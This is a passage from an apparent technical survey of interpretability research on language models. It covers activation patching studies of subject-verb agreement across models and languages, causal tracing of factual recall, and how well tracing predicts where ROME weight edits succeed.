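In GPT-2, the effects followed two patterns across layers. When the verb directly followed the subject, the effects kept rising through the top layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL and every size of GPT-2 showed both patterns, although the larger GPT-2 models spread the effects over more layers. XLNet showed only one pattern, with effects approaching zero in the final layer for every structure. Finlayson and colleagues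 inferred that XLNet uses a single mechanism, perhaps because training on many word orders discourages it from treating nearby and distant words differently.

The position of the patch offers a simpler explanation for much of this. Vig's group patched neurons at the position of the changed word. The zero effect in the top layer indicates that Finlayson's group did the same. A model like GPT-2 computes its prediction from the final-layer state at the last position, so patching that state would have changed the output. In "The athlete", the subject is the last word, so a top-layer patch there acts directly on the prediction. In "The athlete gently", the prediction comes from the state at "gently", and a top-layer patch at "athlete" has no effect because no later attention head can carry the new value to that position.

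One mechanism could therefore produce both curves. XLNet fits this explanation too. It predicts the next word at a separate placeholder position, never at the subject, so the effect of patching the subject should vanish in the top layers whether or not an adverb follows. The explanation doesn't account for the second peak in the upper-middle layers, which may lie just below the heads that read the subject's number.

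The two cases still differ in that only separated agreement needs a step that moves the subject's number to the last position. Whether this amounts to a second mechanism depends on whether the remaining steps are the same, and the curves can't show that.

### Overlapping neurons and uninformative heads

Finlayson and colleagues also asked whether the same neurons mattered in different structures. They scored how similar each pair of structures should be, using features such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of a relative clause. They then compared these scores with the overlap between the top 5% of neurons in each layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores matched the overlap best at layer 21 of 24, where similar structures shared more neurons.

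This comparison is evidence that the model organizes agreement partly by sentence structure, but the researchers had some flexibility in how they made it. They reported the layer that matched best, and they had doubled the weight of distance in their scores because the first version made agreement within a relative clause look too similar to agreement across one.

The neuron overlap in XLNet contradicts the reading that its single curve reflects one mechanism for all structures. If XLNet used one mechanism, the same neurons should matter in every structure, but Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that it had less overlap at its best-matching layer than the other models did. The number of curves does not establish the number of mechanisms.

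The attention heads of GPT-2 Small gave no clear result. Under swap-number, positive and negative effects were about equally common in most structures and their sum was close to zero, so Finlayson and colleagues thought the effects might be noise. When they set each head to zero instead, head 10 in layer 0 mattered in every structure, but it always attended to the second word of the prompt, whatever that word was.

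The failure may come from what Finlayson's group patched. A head that carries number can give the subject the same attention weight whether it is "key" or "keys" but copy different information from it in each case. If the group swapped only the attention weights, as Vig's group had, they would have missed such a head.

### The same curves in five languages

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) translated a subset of the sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. It tested XGLM, a multilingual model that reads from left to right like GPT-2; multilingual BERT, a masked model; and a monolingual masked model for each language. The same two curves appeared in every language, one when the subject and verb were adjacent and the other when something separated them.

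The masked models complicate the explanation based on patch position because they predict the verb at the mask, never at the subject. If the patches were again at the subject, both curves should fall to zero at the top, and any remaining difference between them must have another cause. Mueller and colleagues wrote that they could not tell from their findings whether the model uses the output of a single mechanism in different ways or has two entirely separate mechanisms.

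Their controls did rule out the possibility that the neurons were tracking common word pairs rather than agreement. They ran the same analysis on pairs such as "police officer" and "coaxial cable", and on plausible descriptions such as "red apple". Among the 30 neurons with the largest effects, there was almost no overlap between these controls and agreement in English, but considerable overlap between different agreement structures.

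Overlap between languages was much lower. It was above chance in XGLM but mostly not in multilingual BERT, and even in XGLM most agreement neurons were specific to one language.

Mueller and colleagues also patched larger and larger sets of neurons, adding those with the largest effects first. In multilingual BERT, the total effect for simple agreement was close to 0, yet the best set of neurons had an indirect effect of about 340. They concluded that the model contains many neurons sensitive to agreement, whose influence other neurons cancel, and that behavioral tests underestimate its grammatical ability. But patching a set chosen for its large effects puts the network in a mixed state that no sentence produces. The result shows that these neurons can change the prediction greatly, which does not quite establish that the model has learned the agreement rule.

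### A head that carries the subject's number

Patching the outputs of attention heads gave clearer results. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Gemma 2B on English sentences in which a relative clause separates a subject such as "executive" from "has" or "have". They denoised the residual stream at each layer and position and measured the logit difference between the two verbs.

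In the early layers, the patch had its largest effect at the subject. At layer 13, the information moved to the last position, mainly through head 7. The head's output then fed into one neuron in the same layer's MLP. For plural subjects, it made the neuron's value positive, which promoted "are" and "were". For singular subjects, the value was negative, which promoted "is" and "has".

This is the transport step that agreement requires when other words separate the subject from the verb. It also shows how a single circuit can produce a falling curve at the subject and a rising one at the last position. But all the English sentences had a relative clause before the verb, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same neuron works when the subject and verb are adjacent.

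The circuit was nearly the same in Spanish. Head 7 of layer 13 again had a large effect, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that its output varied mainly along one direction, which separated singular from plural subjects. Adding the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences changed the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. Other likely next words stayed mostly the same. In the later model Gemma 2 2B, a different head played this role, but the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only when the subject was plural.

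This revises the 2022 results, in which most agreement neurons seemed specific to one language. The studies used different models, so differences in training may partly explain the change. The unit of analysis also matters, because two languages can use the same direction in an attention head's output even if their top neurons differ.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used learned features as mediators instead of neurons. In its circuit for agreement across a relative clause, some features detect the subject's number, others detect the start of the phrase that modifies the subject, and later features promote singular or plural verbs. Unlike the 2021 curves, this circuit shows what each part responds to.

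### Heads for distant words

A study of other constructions provides some evidence that separated agreement uses additional components. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) patched heads in Pythia 1B, an open research model, on sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of the distant verb "liked". The same three heads, in layers 7 and 9, mattered across seven constructions of this type. The study found no such common set for words like "any" and "ever", which need a context such as a negation or a question.

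Kumon and Yanaka then amplified the three heads and tested the model on a general grammar benchmark. Agreement improved, but only in sentences where a prepositional phrase or relative clause came before the verb. They suggest that the heads handle structural dependencies in general. This fits the idea that the heads carry information across the intervening words, which isn't necessary when the subject and verb are adjacent, but the model may also have had less room to improve on simple sentences.

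Even clearly different components would not show that the mechanisms differ. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted agreement circuits from five Pythia models using words of different frequency. The circuits looked different for rare and common words, but connections specific to one frequency group also helped on the others, and the connections shared by most circuits recovered nearly all of the accuracy. The corresponding test of the 2021 claim would be to find a circuit on sentences where the subject and verb are adjacent and run it on sentences where they are separated, and vice versa.

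### Agreement across 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison of heads to 29 languages and five model families. They used the template "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]" instead of ordinary sentences, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. They patched each head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, then correlated the resulting maps of important heads between languages within each model.

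The maps were similar across the 24 languages that mark agreement on the verb, especially when the measure was the contrast between the two verb forms rather than the score of the correct form alone. Only the second measure works for languages such as Chinese, where the verb doesn't change, and the maps for those languages had much less in common with those of the first group. The English maps fell in between. They were closer to those of the 24 languages when one of the two pronouns was third-person singular, the only case in which an English verb changes.

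Gidi and colleagues take this as a sign that models reuse the same heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. The result supports Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding across a much wider range of languages. However, part of the contrast could have a simpler explanation. If the verb stays the same, changing the pronoun may barely affect its score, which would leave little for a patch to restore and make the maps noisier.

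They also compared where the important heads attend. Heads in the top 20 for two languages had attention profiles with an average similarity of about 0.93. High similarity is easy to reach, though, because each profile has only three numbers (the shares of attention on the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and the last averages about 0.69 in languages with agreement. The template is another limitation, because a model may use different heads to conjugate a verb on request than it uses in running text.

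### Units common to different kinds of agreement

English also requires agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books") and between reflexive pronouns and their antecedents ("the girl saw herself"). *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2025) compares 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, using 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences per phenomenon. It selects the 1% of units, again coordinates of the residual stream, whose activation magnitude differs most between the two versions.

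On average, two subject-verb phenomena shared 40% of their units, and two determiner-noun phenomena shared 69%. The overlap was 15% to 23% between different kinds of agreement and 6% to 8% between agreement and unrelated phenomena. Finlayson's group had found overlap between sentence structures, and these results extend that finding to different types of agreement. Across 57 languages, the units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more between languages with similar syntax.

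Unlike mediation analysis, the method Kryvosheieva and colleagues used selects units from activations recorded at the end of complete sentences. The selected units react to an error, and need not be those that help the model choose the verb beforehand. To test the units' causal role, they set them to zero. This lowered accuracy by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random units, but the drop ranged from 20.9% in Gemma to 0.8% in DeepSeek. They describe their analyses as primarily correlational.

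In one control, they replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement, which was 15%. Some of the units common to all kinds of agreement may therefore respond to changes in wording more generally.

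## Factual recall: which states carry a fact to the answer

A model can choose the verb form after "The keys to the cabinet" from the word "keys", but to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it must draw on a fact it learned in training. Patching might show where in the network that fact enters. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They treated a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (being in a city) and an object (Seattle), and developed causal tracing to find the states that connect the subject to the object.

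### Three runs on one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as it is. The researchers save the hidden state at every layer and token position.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here those that make up "The Space Needle". The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the model's token embeddings. The rest of the prompt stays the same, but the model has lost most of the information about which building it describes.
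3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one hidden state, at one layer and one position, with its clean value.

If p is the probability of the correct answer in each run, the total effect and the indirect effect of the restored state are

TE = p(clean) − p(corrupted)

IE = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

This is denoising, so the IE is Pearl's natural indirect effect, measured here in percentage points of probability. Using noise avoids the need for a second prompt about another landmark, but the noisy embeddings don't correspond to any real word.

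### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. They report the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

Restoring states had large effects in two regions. One, the late site, is at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers. A large effect there was expected, because the model computes its prediction from that position.

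The other region, the early site, was a surprise. It is at the last token of the subject, "Needle" in the example, in the middle layers. Restoring the layer-15 state at this position recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half of the total effect, even though the embeddings of all the subject's tokens were still noisy. (An appendix puts the average probability after this restoration at 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.)

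The effect at layer 15 may reflect computation in earlier layers. To separate the contributions of MLPs and attention, the researchers restored the outputs of each instead of whole states. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs, in a window centered on layer 17, and at 1.6 points for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Restoring a window of attention outputs centered on layer 32 raised the probability of the answer to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

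Individual facts differ from these averages. Restoring the best state at the last subject token for each prompt raised the probability to 19.5% on average, well above the result for layer 15. However, picking the best of many noisy measurements inflates this figure. In some prompts, the decisive token wasn't the last one in the subject. For "Windows Media Player", the model's answer of Microsoft depended on the state at "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric", the answer of Tokyo did not depend on "Electric". These exceptions make sense if the model has enough information to answer before the name ends.

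### Freezing the MLPs

The windows show that MLP outputs carry information about the fact, but not how those outputs relate to the equally effective hidden states. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the tracing with part of the network disconnected. They again restored a clean state at the last subject token, but kept the MLP outputs at that position fixed to their values from the corrupted run. The restored state could still influence the prediction, but not through those MLPs.

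This measures a path-specific effect, meaning the part of an effect that travels along some routes and not others:

IE without MLPs = p(restored, MLPs frozen) − p(corrupted)

The gap between this quantity and the ordinary IE is the part of the effect that depends on the MLPs.

Restoring a state in the lowest layers had almost no effect once the MLPs were frozen. For states in the higher layers, freezing the MLPs made little difference. Freezing attention outputs instead produced no such transition between lower and higher layers.

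The experiment also shows the order of events. A clean state in a low layer identifies the subject, but the model needs the MLPs above it to get from there to the answer. A state in a higher layer already includes the MLPs' contribution. The frozen MLPs also keep adding outputs computed for a noisy name, which may interfere with the restored state and cause part of the loss in the low layers. But frozen attention outputs also came from the noisy run and did not produce the same loss.

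### The localized factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that an MLP in the middle layers takes in a vector that encodes a subject and puts out a vector that encodes what the model has memorized about it. The outputs of several such MLPs add up, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the last token. The hypothesis localizes a factual association in three ways:

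- by component, in the MLPs;
- by depth, in particular middle layers;
- by position, at the last token of the subject.

The measurements support all three claims as descriptions of activations in GPT-2 XL, averaged over many facts. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers at that token helps bring back the answer, and freezing them blocks the effect of earlier states.

The claim that MLP weights store facts goes beyond the tracing results, because tracing changes only activations. An MLP's output can be decisive because its weights store the fact, or because it transforms something earlier components retrieved. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested the claim separately by editing the weights of one MLP with a method called ROME.

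Two other parts were conjectures. One was that attention only copies. The tracing results show that attention outputs matter at the last token, but not that copying is all attention does. The other was that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact equally well, based on an earlier finding that reordering a transformer's layers has little effect on its behavior.

### Blocking the route to the answer

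Restoring a state shows that it contains useful information, but not when that information reaches the position where the model predicts the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the information gets there in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

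Only attention moves information between positions. Setting the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity blocks that connection, because the softmax turns the score into a weight of zero. "Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" used this method to stop the last position from attending to the subject, or to the other words of the prompt. It blocked nine neighboring layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J, because blocking a single layer would have let the information through in the next one. Information may still have moved in layers below the block.

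Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in lower layers. This order across layers was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt. From these and further experiments, Geva and colleagues derived three steps in factual recall.

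**Subject enrichment.** "Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" examined the state at the last subject token by converting it into vocabulary scores, as if it were the final state, and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The paper then measured the share of the 50 that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% for the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the outputs of ten early MLPs reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

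In relation propagation, information from the words that express the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does. The state there can then specify which kind of attribute to retrieve.

**Attribute extraction.** Attention heads in the upper layers combine this request with the enriched subject. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's final answer was the highest-scoring token in at least one layer's attention output at the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other words lowered it to 31.5%.

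The vocabulary scores in the enrichment experiment have the same weakness as a probe, and they are only approximate, especially in early layers. A patching experiment gives better evidence that enrichment matters for the answer. When Geva and colleagues patched the subject's state from an early layer into the upper attention layers, the share of prompts with a successful extraction fell by up to 50%.

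Their findings support the early role of MLPs but weaken the idea that attention merely copies. In the enriched subject state, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average. In the attention output of a successful extraction, it ranked first, so attention had selected it from many candidates. In 30.2% of successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one attention head's weights mapped a subject token directly to the answer, so the attention weights may hold some of the factual knowledge. The MLPs involved in enrichment were also spread across the lower layers, so looking only at the middle layers would miss some of them.

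### Several routes to the same fact

The three steps form a single chain, in which the model combines the subject with the relation and retrieves one attribute. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that Pythia-2.8b also uses simpler routes, none of which is usually enough on its own.

Their main tool was direct logit attribution, which relies on the additive structure of the residual stream. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the components' outputs and u is the vector that converts the final state into the logit for "Italy", then apart from a normalization step

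logit("Italy") = u·embedding + u·c₁ + u·c₂ + …

Each term is one component's direct contribution. The output of an attention head is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could also divide its contribution between the subject and the relation. On prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four sources of support for the correct answer:

- Subject heads read the subject and raise its attributes, whatever the prompt asks for. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball".
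- Relation heads read the relation and raise many possible answers, such as a range of countries, with no preference for the correct one.
- Mixed heads read both and favor the correct answer while also raising others.
- MLPs at the last token raise many answers that fit the relation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and relation heads add 2 to the scores of "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" then scores 4 and the other three score 2, so the sum singles out "Italy" even though neither group of heads does so alone.

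The empirical claim is that the contributions to the logits differ in kind and overlap on the correct answer. Additivity itself is not a finding, because the logits are always a sum. The evidence comes mainly from a small handwritten dataset, and direct logit attribution omits whatever a component contributes through later components. Chughtai and colleagues saw similar mechanisms in other models, but in larger ones the relation heads seemed less independent of the subject.

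Causal tracing can't detect heads that respond only to the relation, because the noise changes only the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top relation heads in Pythia, average performance did not fall, and they took this as evidence that these heads don't depend on the subject. Tracing thus finds the states that carry information about the subject, but this information is only part of what produces the answer.

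Some measures also hide the relation heads. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) adapts tracing to models that send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. It measures the logit difference between the true answer and a false one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" after "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". A head that raised the logits of all place names equally would not change this difference.

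### Tracing in other models

Meng and colleagues repeated the tracing on GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The early MLP site appeared at the last subject token in all four models, although the peak layers differed. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also had a visible effect at that token. The researchers suggested that these models have fewer layers in which to process the subject's name.

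Later studies extended the result to other model families. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) shows average traces for GPT-J and Llama-2 7B that resemble those for GPT-2 XL. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports the early MLP site in two multilingual models, EuroLLM and mT5. In mT5, which processes the whole prompt with a separate encoder, the site spans all the encoder's layers, and the first subject token matters almost as much as the last. The late site in these models depends on MLPs as well as attention.

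In the broadest comparison, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. The GPT and Llama models mostly showed the familiar early MLP site, but in Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention outputs at the last subject token also had large effects. In the two of these Qwen and DeepSeek models they examined most closely, the attention effects were concentrated in a single layer.

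They then severed the most important attention or MLP layers, as in the frozen-MLP experiment. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

On this test, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues suggest that severing attention has a small effect because information reaches its destination by other routes. In a third experiment, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention substantially lowered this count in Qwen. They concluded that Qwen stores much of its factual knowledge in early attention layers.

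The results don't require that conclusion, because early attention could prepare a representation of the subject from which the MLPs then retrieve the facts. Restoring the attention outputs would help in that case, but the MLPs would still be indispensable. Zeroing five layers can also damage the model in general, just as switching off two neurons in Llama-7B damaged its arithmetic. One control limits the first explanation. The attention effect persisted for single-token subjects, so it can't come only from joining the pieces of a longer name.

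The cause of the difference is unknown. Choe and colleagues compared the size of the MLPs, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary, and none of these separated the two groups of models. A DeepSeek model built on Llama showed no clear attention effect, so the pattern seems to follow the base model.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a milder version of the same exception in Qwen2.5-7B, where early attention contributed but the main early site was still in the MLPs.

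They were mainly interested in masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. GPT-2 has to process the subject at "Needle" without access to the later words that give the relation. A diffusion model can use those words, so it could in principle combine subject and relation at any position.

Even so, tracing found the early MLP site at the last subject token in both diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA is the stronger evidence because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model. The early site therefore doesn't depend on processing text from left to right. The effects in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out than in the comparable left-to-right models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, even when Park and Jo compared facts that the models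 predicted with similar confidence.

### When the early site is missing or moves

The early site can disappear when the subject is shown in an image instead of named in text. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) examines LLaVA-style vision-language models, which are language models further trained to accept images. The original language models had both sites, but the LLaVA models had only the late one, although they contained the same kind of early MLPs. A likely reason, reflected in the title, is that a model may not identify the object in an image until its middle layers, which is too late for the early MLPs to add facts about it.

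Tracing can also fail to find a site because the model can't do the task. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, asked GPT-2 Large and XL to judge whether statements such as "A man swallows a paintball" were plausible. The models performed poorly, and tracing showed no pattern. After training on the task, the same models had clear sites at the subject, the verb and the object. If a model is near chance on the clean prompt, noise removes little performance for a restored state to recover. The three sites also show that the last subject token isn't special when the answer depends on every part of the sentence.

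Tracing a single fact is less stable than the averages suggest. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which introduces a tool for exploring and editing facts in transformers, traces the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three wordings:

| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

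This is only one fact, but comparing the last two prompts is useful because both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". A model that processes text from left to right computes the same clean states for these words in both. If the peaks are at the subject, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how later positions use the subject's state, or from the random noise, rather than from the model retrieving the fact in a different layer there. The strongest layer in a trace thus depends partly on the rest of the sentence, even when the model processes the subject identically.

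## Factual recall: whether tracing shows where a fact can be edited

Meng and colleagues used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether the weights of middle-layer MLPs store facts. If an MLP stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a suitable change to its weights should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris however the prompt is worded, without changing the locations it gives for other landmarks.

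### How ROME rewrites a fact

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first produces the activations of the MLP neurons, and the second, W, turns those activations into the MLP's output. ROME treats W as a key-value memory. The vector of neuron activations is the key k, and the output Wk is the value that the memory returns for it. An edit has three steps:

1. Find a key k* for the subject. The researchers run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts, read the neuron activations at the last subject token, and average them.
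2. Find a value v* for the new fact. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. The new vector replaces everything the MLP outputs for the Space Needle, not only its city, so a second term in the objective keeps the predictions for "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Insert the pair into the matrix:

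Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The difference v* − Wk* is the gap between the value the memory should return and the one it returns now. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among keys. Multiplying k* by C⁻¹ shrinks its components along those common directions, so the edit relies on what is unusual about this subject and disturbs other keys less. The denominator scales the update so that Ŵk* equals v* exactly. The update is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank one.

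Suppose, for example, that a key has two coordinates, the output is a single number, and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let k* be (1, 1), the current output 2 and the desired output 7. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1), the denominator is 1.25, and Λ is 5/1.25 = 4, so the edit adds (1, 4) to W. This raises the output for k* by the required 5. The output for a key of (1, 0), which lies in the common direction, shifts by only 1. Without C, the edit would have added (2.5, 2.5), and the output for that key would have shifted by 2.5.

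### Results on zsRE and CounterFact

Researchers judge an edit by three criteria. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the edited prompt, generalization is whether it works on paraphrases of that prompt, and specificity is whether it leaves other facts unchanged.

The first test used 10,000 records from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Efficacy, the share of edits after which the new answer was the model's top prediction, was 99.8% for ROME in GPT-2 XL, but simple fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. ROME also did well on paraphrases, though less well than two editing networks trained on zsRE. Specificity barely differed between methods, ranging from 23.2% to 24.9% compared with 24.2% for the unedited model, because zsRE tests each edit on an unrelated fact that even an imprecise edit is unlikely to affect.

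Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability. An edit has efficacy if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, and generalization if the same holds for paraphrases. It has specificity if the true answer remains more probable for similar subjects that share it, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three measures. MEND is a separate network trained to edit the model's weights.

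| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Each of the other methods either failed on many paraphrases or changed the answers for neighboring subjects. When MEND changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, it also turned Robert Millikan, another physicist, into a medical scientist. ROME made the same edit without changing Millikan's field. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the city of the Space Needle does not change the answer to a question about Seattle's iconic landmark.

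To connect these results to tracing, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers. Generalization peaked at layer 18, and the MLP window with the largest tracing effect was centered at layer 17. They took this as confirmation that the traced MLPs store the facts.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

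Both sides of that comparison are averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing for each fact separately. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token as the tracing effect for that depth. They then edited the same fact with ROME at nine different layers, and measured success with a rewrite score:

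rewrite score = (p(false answer) after − p(false answer) before) / (1 − p(false answer) before)

An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

ROME edits GPT-J at layer 6 by default. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects far from that layer, for example in layers 16 to 20, but editing them at layer 6 still worked. Across facts, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was −0.13, so edits tended to be slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

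Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to all the edits together. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. They were also similar when the researchers measured effects only at the last subject token, or when they located facts by zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them.

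Perhaps inserting a false fact is simply too different from what tracing measures. To check this, they tried four other editing problems, each with ROME, with MEMIT (a successor of ROME that spreads the update over several layers) and with two kinds of fine-tuning. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the five problems are:

| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Largest gain in variance explained by adding tracing |
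|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" although the subject is noisy | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has no practical use, but it has the same noisy input and the same goal as tracing. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

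### Why the averages can agree when the facts do not

Meng's group compared average results across layers, while Hase's group tested whether the facts that trace more strongly to a given layer are also easier to edit there. Suppose that six of ten facts trace most strongly to layer 6 and four to layer 18, but all ten are easiest to edit at layer 6. Average tracing strength and average editing success then both peak at layer 6. Choosing each fact's layer from its trace would still give the wrong layer for four of the ten facts, so editing layer 6 every time would work better.

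Hase and colleagues' negative result concerns which layer to edit. They did not test whether tracing identifies the right token or the right kind of component for each fact, and they credit it with drawing attention to MLPs at the last subject token. Later work supports the choice of token. Park and Jo edited masked diffusion models and found that edit success was highest at the last subject token and dropped sharply at positions after the subject. The best layers only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring edit success directly.

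### What could separate a trace from an edit

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing finds the activations that carry information about the answer, but the weights at that depth may not be the best ones to change, and they may not be where the information is stored.

Hase and colleagues also propose that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." ROME's procedure makes this plausible. It optimizes the vector v* with the rest of the network running, so it can find one strong enough to outweigh whatever later layers add. An edit in a layer after the fact's original source can likewise replace information that has already arrived. On this view, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that it held the original one. One difficulty, which Hase and colleagues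 note, is that a transformer's layers are not interchangeable, so it should matter where information enters. Both groups cite the same 2021 study of BERT on this point, but Meng's group cites it for the claim that reordering layers does little harm, and Hase's cites it for the claim that arbitrary reordering does great harm.

A third possible explanation, though at most a partial one, is that the editing measures are too coarse. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation between facts for tracing to predict. But paraphrase scores varied much more. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, and adding tracing raised that by just 2.4 points.

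The traces may also be too noisy to predict anything about a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* located the Space Needle's link to Seattle at layer 18 with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". An edit changes the same weights for both wordings, so the two traces would imply different layers for the same edit.

### Choosing components by their role

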